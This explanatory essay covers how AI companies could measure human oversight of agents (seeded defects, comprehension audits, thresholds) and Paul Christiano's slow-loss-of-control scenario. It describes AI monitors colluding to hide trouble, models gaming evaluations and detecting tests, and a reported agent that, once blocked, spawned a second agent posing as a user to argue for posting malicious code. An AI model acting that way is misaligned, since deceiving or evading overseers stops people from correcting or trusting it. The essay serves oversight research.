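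It matters whether a fault is found before or after release, because careful reviewers often get the riskiest work. For example, suppose 10% of changes to payment code are faulty, and careful reviewers catch 70% of those. Only 3% of changes to buttons are faulty, and nobody reviews them. In both groups, 3% of changes are released with a fault. A company that counted only the faults found after release would conclude that careful review made no difference. If it also counted the faults found during review, it would see that reviewers had stopped seven faults in every 100 payment changes.

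Retrospectives can't include a fault that nobody finds. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing checks may be better at finding human errors than AI errors, which would make AI work look better than it is. People may not agree on what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. Of the ways of measuring oversight that Chan and colleagues recommend to companies, retrospectives take the most effort.

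### Six indicators and how people could game them

A company could check whether its reviewers are keeping up by combining retrospectives with simpler indicators. All of them can raise false alarms, and people under pressure to report good figures can manipulate them.

| Indicator | Sign of trouble | Possible false alarm | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per reviewer hour | Rises | The extra changes are small or harmless | Record other work as review time |
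| Review coverage | Falls | Reviewers now concentrate on the riskiest changes | Approve changes without reading them |
| Catch rate on seeded defects | Falls | The planted faults were harder this time | Plant obvious faults or warn the reviewers |
| Time to discovery | Rises | A clean-up turned up many old faults | Leave old faults out of the records |
| Surprise failures | Rise | The company began to record failures more carefully | Attach a warning to every change |
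| Unaided comprehension | Falls | Several experts have just left | Rehearse the answers |

An improvement in a measure can also be misleading. For example, coverage rises if a company splits one large change that nobody reads into a hundred small ones that reviewers approve at a glance.

### How much reviewers can examine

Suppose a company's reviewers have 200 hours a month and a proper review takes 40 minutes, so they can examine 300 changes a month. Suppose also that one change in ten is faulty, and that reviewers pick changes at random and catch 60% of the faulty ones they examine.

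| | 1,000 changes a month | 4,000 changes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 300 (30%) | 300 (7.5%) |
| Faulty changes | 100 | 400 |
| Faulty changes caught | 18 | 18 |
| Faulty changes missed | 82 | 382 |

The reviewers work as hard and as well in the second month as in the first, but they miss more than four times as many faulty changes. Reviewing all 4,000 changes properly would take about 2,667 hours.

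The company could report 100% coverage even if its reviewers spent only three minutes on each change. Records of how long reviews take would show this, and Chan and colleagues suggest software that tracks how researchers divide their time between activities, including reviewing AI output. This raises privacy concerns, and the software can't measure how hard someone is thinking, so a change left open on the screen during lunch would count as a long review.

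Low coverage may be reasonable if reviewers choose the riskiest changes. If 300 of the 4,000 changes affect payments or security, and reviewers read exactly those, they may prevent most of the serious harm with 7.5% coverage.

### How many faults reviewers catch

A company can estimate what share of defects its reviewers catch by planting some in the work they review. If it plants 50 and they catch 30, the catch rate is 60%. With so few defects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. If reviewers caught 25 of 50 in the next test, the fall from 60% to 50% could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the company would need to plant nearly 400 defects in each test.

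The planted faults also have to resemble the real ones. If the company uses the same 50 defects every year while its agents take on harder work, the catch rate may hold steady even as reviewers miss more real faults. It would help to use both a fixed set, which shows whether the reviewers themselves are getting better or worse, and a set based on current work, which shows whether they are keeping up with it. The test should also include sound changes, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

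Chan and colleagues propose a related test in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage research, for example by manipulating results, and measures how often the company's safeguards, including both people and automatic monitors, detect it. The test has to run in an isolated copy of the company's systems, which makes it less realistic, and it doesn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to.

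Companies can also estimate how many real defects remain without planting any. Two reviewers examine the same work separately. The first finds 30 defects, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found 60% of the first reviewer's defects (18 of 30). If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the defects, the total is 40:

(30 × 24) ÷ 18 = 40

Together the two reviewers know of 36 (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

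The estimate assumes that each reviewer is just as likely to find a defect the other found as one the other missed. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the work contains another 20 defects that neither reviewer could recognise, the true total is 60, but the formula still gives 40. If the reviewers specialise, with one looking mainly for security holes and the other for slow code, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate is too high. Two AI reviewers would be a poor choice for this method, because different models tend to miss many of the same defects.

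### Faults that come as a surprise

A short time to discovery is usually good, but recent work always looks better than old work on this measure because its slower-to-surface faults haven't been found yet. Suppose half of the faults in a program surface after one month and the other half after 18 months. Six months after release, the average time to discovery is one month. Two years after release, it is nine and a half months, although neither the program nor its reviewers have changed. To compare years fairly, evaluators could measure each year's work at the same age, for instance by counting the faults people found within six months of release.

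Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures describe automation that has already happened. A company that waits for a bad trend to appear may therefore have much less time to respond.

To measure surprise, a company could ask reviewers to record, whenever they accept a change, the chance that it will need an urgent repair within 90 days. Reviewers who put the chance at 2% for each of 500 changes should expect about 10 to need repair. If 30 do, the reviewers were badly overconfident. These predictions are harder to game than a count of unexpected failures, because a cautious reviewer who gave every change a 20% chance would be predicting 100 repairs and would prove too pessimistic.

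### A minimum level of understanding

These measures mostly show how well people find faults. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people also need to understand the work well enough to step in when something goes wrong. They call this minimum understanding the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. Meeting it takes three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. A person must be able to find errors in plausible-looking output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help.

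An engineer checking the refund program might notice that some customers got too much money but not know which part of the code was responsible. The engineer would then have to hand the problem back and hope that the agent can fix it. Lin and colleagues treat this habit as a sign that a software team has fallen below the threshold.

One recommendation is to test people occasionally without AI assistance. Programmers might diagnose a planted bug, trace the cause of a past failure, or explain which conditions must always hold in a program. They don't have to write the whole program by hand or remember commands. A doctor might review a chart that contains a planted error.

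Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses abruptly once understanding falls below the threshold. An emergency could suddenly reveal a long decline that nobody had reason to notice during routine work. But they offer no measurements of where the threshold lies, and understanding might instead fade gradually as engineers lose track of one part of a system after another. A company would have to choose its own passing mark, and a sensible one would depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

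Tests of understanding can become a formality. Lin and colleagues expect people to give stock answers if their employer asks them to think carefully but rewards speed.

### Comprehension audits

Lin and colleagues do not say how to apply their threshold at a company that develops advanced AI. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a procedure called a *comprehension audit*. An auditor from outside the team selects a *contribution*, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes, most or all of them made by agents. The people who directed the work and accepted the result must explain it in an oral examination.

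The examination resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The team gets too little notice to learn the material from scratch. Team members may use AI tools to find and display parts of the work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when it gave its approval.

Each important aspect needs someone on the team who can explain it, but no single person has to know everything. The auditors expect deep understanding of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the findings. They don't ask people to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what anyone in the industry knows.

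There are three grades:

- A team *passes* if it shows adequate understanding of everything the auditors examine.
- A *conditional pass* means that the team has a gap in a less important area and must fix it by a deadline.
- If the team *fails*, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands it.

After repeated failures, the company would have to withdraw affected releases and stop the responsible unit from making new ones. Teams could appeal, but restrictions would normally stay in place during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues want to protect individuals from punishment so that they have less reason to bluff.

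Two fictional cases, which Claude Fable generated and Bodkin and colleagues edited, illustrate the standard. In the first, a team has built a program that tries many ways of training a model and automatically promotes the version with the best score. Someone has reviewed every change, and the team can explain the overall design. An auditor asks what happens when a training run stops early. The team leader answers that the program leaves that run out of the ranking. In fact, the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished version could win. Nobody on the team knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the standard.

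In the second case, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. The engineer can list possible causes but admits having no good reason to leave out the first result. This team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer understands what happened. An audit tests whether people could recognise and explain a problem. A pass is therefore not evidence that the work is correct, and a company still needs other checks to find out whether it is.

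### What a small number of audits can reveal

If a fraction f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to calculate how many audits a company needs.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
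| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits per quarter have a 99% chance of revealing a problem that affects 25% of the work, if auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance drops to about 90%.

Finding one failure is also much easier than measuring how common failures are. If 4 of 17 teams fail, the true failure rate could be between about 10% and 47%. If all 17 pass, it could still be as high as 16%. A small programme can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but it can't show whether the problem grew or shrank from one quarter to the next.

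### Objections to the audits

Teams could study for the examination, and auditors could be lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues suggest addressing the first problem by giving short notice and asking unplanned follow-up questions. For the second, they prefer mandatory audits by outsiders whom the company did not choose. Such audits would help, but few organisations have the expertise to do them, and those that do have only a handful of possible clients.

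Companies racing to develop AI may also weaken the rules when an audit threatens to delay an important release. Bodkin and colleagues concede that voluntary commitments are vulnerable to this, and think binding rules for all competitors would be the strongest protection.

They also expect people to make more effort to understand their work if they know an auditor may ask about it. They base this on the flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, which supports the idea only weakly, because assigning accountability to pilots made no significant difference. An oral examination might motivate people more strongly, but nobody has tested this.

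A more basic objection is that the audits could stop good work. An agent may produce a sound improvement that its supervisors can't explain, and an AI reviewer may have checked it more thoroughly than they could. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies should not let AI reviewers replace human understanding until someone has shown that this is safe. That is reasonable for work that could cause severe harm, such as training a more capable model. It would be excessive for most ordinary software, but they designed the procedure for leading AI developers.

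As of October 2026, no company had piloted the audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial of at least 22 audits, which would take two auditors about 1,000 hours in total and the company's staff about 150, not counting preparation such as training the auditors. The two auditors would grade each team independently and should agree at least 90% of the time. If they found hardly any gaps in the staff's understanding, the trial as planned couldn't show whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. The trial could test this by including a few people who had deliberately not studied the work and checking whether the auditors noticed.

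### What companies publish

Companies mostly publish figures on how much agents do. OpenAI reports how long agents run, how many experiments researchers carry out, how often agents succeed and how often people intervene. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's R&D is done by AI, how well the company can oversee and intervene in agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power.

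Some of these figures are hard to interpret. For instance, several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems noticed fewer people coming, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI attributes this to agents that are good at troubleshooting. That is probably right, but researchers may also have lost a regular chance to learn from colleagues how their systems work.

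None of the published figures measures whether staff understand what agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues found no figures on how well documentation matches the code, and Chan and colleagues noted in March that there was little data on how often AI-introduced errors get past human review.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what companies report. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private information for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its internal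 risk teams', and to have them monitor measures such as its own three.

### Whether any threshold triggers action

AI companies do set thresholds for their models' capabilities. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, rates a model "High" if it helps the company's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineering assistant would. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used to train models of this class fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. The threshold therefore changed which models OpenAI trained much more than how much training it did.

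No comparable threshold applies to human oversight. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said what level of its published measures would lead it to limit its use of agents. OpenAI did pause some training in July after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, but not because a measure of oversight had fallen too low.

People can disagree about whether a model has crossed even a clear threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

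The same dispute could easily arise over a threshold for human review. Suppose a company promises to delegate less if its reviewers' catch rate falls below 50%, and they catch 30 of 50 seeded defects. The measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could be as low as 46%. The company would need to decide before the test whether it must delegate less when the rate might be below 50%, or only when it almost certainly is. The first rule would require reviewers to catch at least 33 of the 50 defects for the company to carry on as before, while the second would let it carry on with as few as 18.

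## How failing evaluation could lead to a slow loss of control

If no minimum level of human oversight triggers action, oversight could keep declining while the products improve and the profits grow. In 2021, Paul Christiano wrote an informal story about how this could happen to a whole society. It describes a *slow failure*, a gradual loss of human control in which most visible measures keep looking good.

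### An economy that people can no longer inspect

In Christiano's story, AI systems start running factories, warehouses and building sites, and advising investors. At first people can judge whether a factory design is good. As the designs get more complicated, engineers lose track of what the robots are doing and can't tell whether a cheaper design gives up too much reliability. Investment advice comes to depend on forecasts that no person can assess, such as how the price of electricity will move over the next six months.

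People therefore judge the systems by results. They can see that companies pay their shareholders, customers like the products, and their own savings are growing.

Some of the AI systems cheat, and people find remedies. One financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, so developers start penalising advisers for any fraud discovered later. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, so its owners score it on the corrected figures and add a large penalty. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the messages coming out of it to hide the loss, so the army starts checking satellite images too.

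These remedies work, and people extend them by auditing the auditors and installing hundreds of cameras in case somebody tampers with one. But AI systems build and maintain more and more of this monitoring, and people can't judge whether it is any good. Inspectors who take a factory apart find machines they don't understand. To learn whether the factory makes consumer goods or weapons, they have to ask another AI system, which has also learned to prevent reports of trouble.

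Warnings also become useless. Some AI auditors report no problem, while others, which developers trained to be more sceptical, always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. By then, people receive the same reports whether the world is going well or only looks that way. Eventually the machines seize the sensors and data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while the reports continue to show no problems.

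A reader asked Christiano why one AI monitor wouldn't expose the others to earn a reward. He replied that if a monitor could make the danger understandable, developers would train it to do so. The story therefore requires plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after another system has pointed out every problem with them. That condition is hard to meet, and experiments with AI critiques and debate are the closest existing tests of it.

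Christiano's story, which he didn't offer as his main forecast, assumes that making AI do what people want is harder than he expected and that society handles AI more competently than he expected. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He thought open fraud and disorder might well come much earlier in a less competent society.

### The five links of the argument

The reasoning behind the story is a chain, and each link depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

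1. Delegation outruns understanding. This assumes that people hand over larger and harder work faster than they improve at evaluating it, even with AI help. In public software projects, reviewers now leave fewer comments on longer changes, and Recchia's freelancers were no more accurate than the model they were judging. On the other side, reviews took longer at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, and proof checkers let people trust proofs that nobody has read.

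2. Results replace reasons. People have to accept work they can't follow instead of turning it down. Christiano once gave the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody understands. The laboratory can build it and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many things AI could do. Some developers in Dhanorkar's interviews already accepted work they couldn't judge, but they mostly delegated small jobs.

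3. Selection favours what looks good. The measure must sometimes reward bad work, and training or repeated attempts must find those cases. Yao's audit of benchmark tests supports the first part. Wen's experiment on training for approval supports the second, though faults in the training code weaken it. OpenAI's newer models also stay within their permissions much more reliably than older ones in its own test.

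4. People judge the fixes by the same results. *What failure looks like* argues that people can repair faulty measures for a while, but that the job eventually becomes too hard for human reasoning. They then have to find repairs by trial and error, which requires another easily measured goal. The assumption is that no independent check remains. AI reviewers do share many of one another's mistakes. But Anthropic's researchers could still understand the methods their agents had invented, and they disqualified the ones that cheated.

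5. No agreed moment of failure arrives. Either the harm is too gradual or ambiguous for people to agree that something has gone wrong, or stopping has become too expensive by the time they do. METR and Anthropic have already differed over whether some models might have crossed a warning threshold. The financial precedent partly contradicts this link, because nobody could miss the collapses of 1998 and 2008, although they followed years of good records.

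This kind of failure can happen only if all five links hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do. The whole chain then has a 33% chance of holding (0.8⁵). A reform that cut the chance for one link to 20% would lower the total to about 8%, so people could reduce this risk without a remedy for every link. The other ways AI could cause a disaster would remain.

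### Why visible failures may not correct the course

Christiano explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) why a series of small failures might not make AI safer, even though people tend to fix the faults they can see. He compared an AI system to an employee who cares only about getting a good performance review. When managers discover misconduct that the last review missed, they can base the next review on a longer period. A clever employee will then avoid anything likely to come out within that period. This solves every problem the managers have seen so far, but the problems that remain are slower or more elaborate than any they have seen.

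Suppose an AI investment adviser could profit from 100 kinds of fraud, of which 70 come to light within a year, 20 in the following two years and 10 only after that. If developers score its advice after one year, it learns to avoid the first 70. Some of the next 20 then cause a scandal, so the developers start scoring its advice after three years instead, and it learns to avoid those too. This prevents 90 kinds of fraud, but the adviser's three-year record now looks the same as an honest adviser's, so the developers can't tell from it whether the other 10 remain.

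Waiting longer also has a practical limit. A company that replaces its models every few months can't wait three years to see how each one's advice turned out. Rare harms are even harder to learn from, because results can look good for years before one occurs, as they did for investors in funds that sold insurance against a crash.

Some repairs may remove the underlying cause of a failure, but Christiano said it can be hard to tell these from "band-aids" that fix only the current problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. The penalty would have looked like a successful repair to anyone who monitored only that reasoning.

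Even a failure that everyone notices may not change much. Christiano suggested to Filan that people might explain it away by saying they had fixed that problem, which is harder to do after a plane crash. Companies might also argue that if they stopped, someone less careful would carry on.

But Christiano was not very convinced by arguments that failures would be totally unobservable. He thought many badly trained systems might cheat in mundane ways that researchers can study, such as exploiting a loophole to get a better review. He was less sure that people would accept such small cases as evidence about much larger ones.

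Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Hubinger argues that if developers only had to train away faults they can easily detect, alignment would be the easiest kind of problem, though they could still fail at it. Hubinger is quite positive about how current models behave but remains very worried about future ones. A developer's success in correcting visible misbehaviour is therefore good news, but it is little evidence about the faults Christiano describes.

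### The objection that people already manage smarter agents

People have always hired others who know more than they do. Economists call the person who hires the *principal* and the person who does the work the *agent*. When the principal can't fully see what the agent knows and does, the agent can gain more than the principal would otherwise have to pay. This extra gain is called an *agency rent*.

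In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used this research to criticise Christiano's 2019 essay. Hanson finds it plausible that losses to agents grow roughly in proportion to the work they do. If a company gets $100 of value from hired work and loses $10 to agency problems, it keeps $90. With ten times as much work, it loses $100 and keeps $900. People would then lose more in rents with more capable AI but still be much better off.

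Hanson also notes that the research has not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to manage the kingdom, and doubts that more capable managers would leave the child worse off. On this view, anyone who thinks AI is a special case should have to show why.

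Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the opposite point by comparing human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" (quoted in Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Neither comparison proves much, but Hanson's monarch, unlike Hinton's child, can choose among many advisers. In a real court, rivals would understand what an adviser was doing and might gain by exposing it. That protection is weaker if all the rivals are AI systems that tend to make the same mistakes.

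Christiano replied that his argument doesn't need unusually large rents. Ordinary ones could make AI systems collectively rich, and people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth. Suppose people own everything in an economy worth $100 trillion, which then grows to $1,000 trillion, with AI systems controlling 70% of it. People are then three times as rich but hold only 30% of the total. On Christiano's view, they are better off in absolute terms unless a conflict with the AI systems leaves them worse off.

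This answers Hanson's point about the size of the losses, but it is unclear whether AI systems could keep their gains and use them for their own ends. Today the companies that own the systems collect the money.

A second reply is that in most of the economic models, the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett gave the example of someone who rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide and expects it to capture the gas, unaware of a chemical reaction that would also do the job but indirectly kill everyone. Garrett said that such a case is easy to model, and that economists may have paid it little attention because the conclusion is so immediate. Models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent are also scarce. Researchers who searched for them and consulted several specialists found only two papers.

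These gaps weaken Hanson's evidence but don't show that Christiano is right. Hanson's list of what makes agents hard to manage is more helpful. Losses tend to be larger when other agents can't see the relevant information either, when outcomes are a noisy guide to effort, when agents are hard to replace, and when they can easily coordinate. The first two conditions apply to much of the work that companies now delegate to AI. The third mostly doesn't, because a company can run many copies of a model and switch suppliers, and competition between agents should keep rents down. AI agents may or may not find it easy to coordinate, but copies of one model can make the same mistake without communicating.

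Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI risk, objected that since the Industrial Revolution people have used imperfect measures more and more, and pursued them harder, while life has kept getting better. This is a good reason to doubt that imperfect measures generally lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence about work that no person understands, because for most of that time some engineer or accountant could still explain how the results were produced.

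### What Christiano has said since

In 2021, Christiano told Filan there was a 5–10% chance that within ten years AI would be able to do most human work much faster. He put the chance at about 25% within 20 years and 50% within 40. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and now expects very powerful AI much sooner.

In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and that nobody, not even the US president, could stop them. He considered the chance "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

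The following week, in an interview with Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

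His main short-term worry is that AI companies will automate their own research and lose control of systems that improve within months. That would be much faster than the failure in his story, which he had imagined unfolding over about three years. Failing evaluation still matters in this account. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. In Patel's summary, he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but no current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

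*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning in Toronto that models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust to what the evaluator appears to be looking for. He also said that an AI system resisting control could create so much confusion that ordinary people wouldn't know whether to blame the AI, the government or technology companies. In that case, people might not agree on when a failure became apparent, even if it was fast and violent.

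As an example of deception, he described a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. When a person blocked it, according to Field, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. This is evidence that an agent may try to mislead the people who review its work, but not that such attempts go unnoticed, since people found out about this one.

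Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have outlined much the same picture a decade ago, apart from the timing. The main change is in his estimate of how capable AI is. Constantin mentions that Christiano's reasons include the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Those results are strong evidence of AI's capability, but they don't measure whether people are losing the ability to evaluate AI.

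### What would count against the chain

More good results wouldn't rule out a slow failure, because a slow failure would produce them too. Evidence against the chain has to come from observations that would turn out differently if evaluation were failing.

The first link would look doubtful if reviewers kept catching the same share of realistic planted faults for several years while agents took on harder work. The second would also look doubtful if AI companies regularly turned down profitable work that none of their staff could explain, or if surprise audits found that staff could explain nearly all of the agents' work.

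Researchers could test the third link by training a model harder and harder on one measure and having independent experts examine qualities the measure leaves out. If those qualities kept improving along with the score, selection would be doing less damage than Christiano fears.

A company could test the fourth link by secretly corrupting part of its own monitoring, for instance by feeding false records to an AI auditor. If people repeatedly found the corruption without help from the systems under test, they would still have an independent check. The test is most informative when the people who plant the false records don't know how the investigators will look for them.

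The fifth link concerns how people respond to bad news. OpenAI paused some of its training in July because of a visible failure, which counts somewhat against this link. Stronger evidence against it would be a company that set a minimum level of human oversight in advance, fell below it while its products were still doing well, and then delegated less even though a competitor did not cut back.
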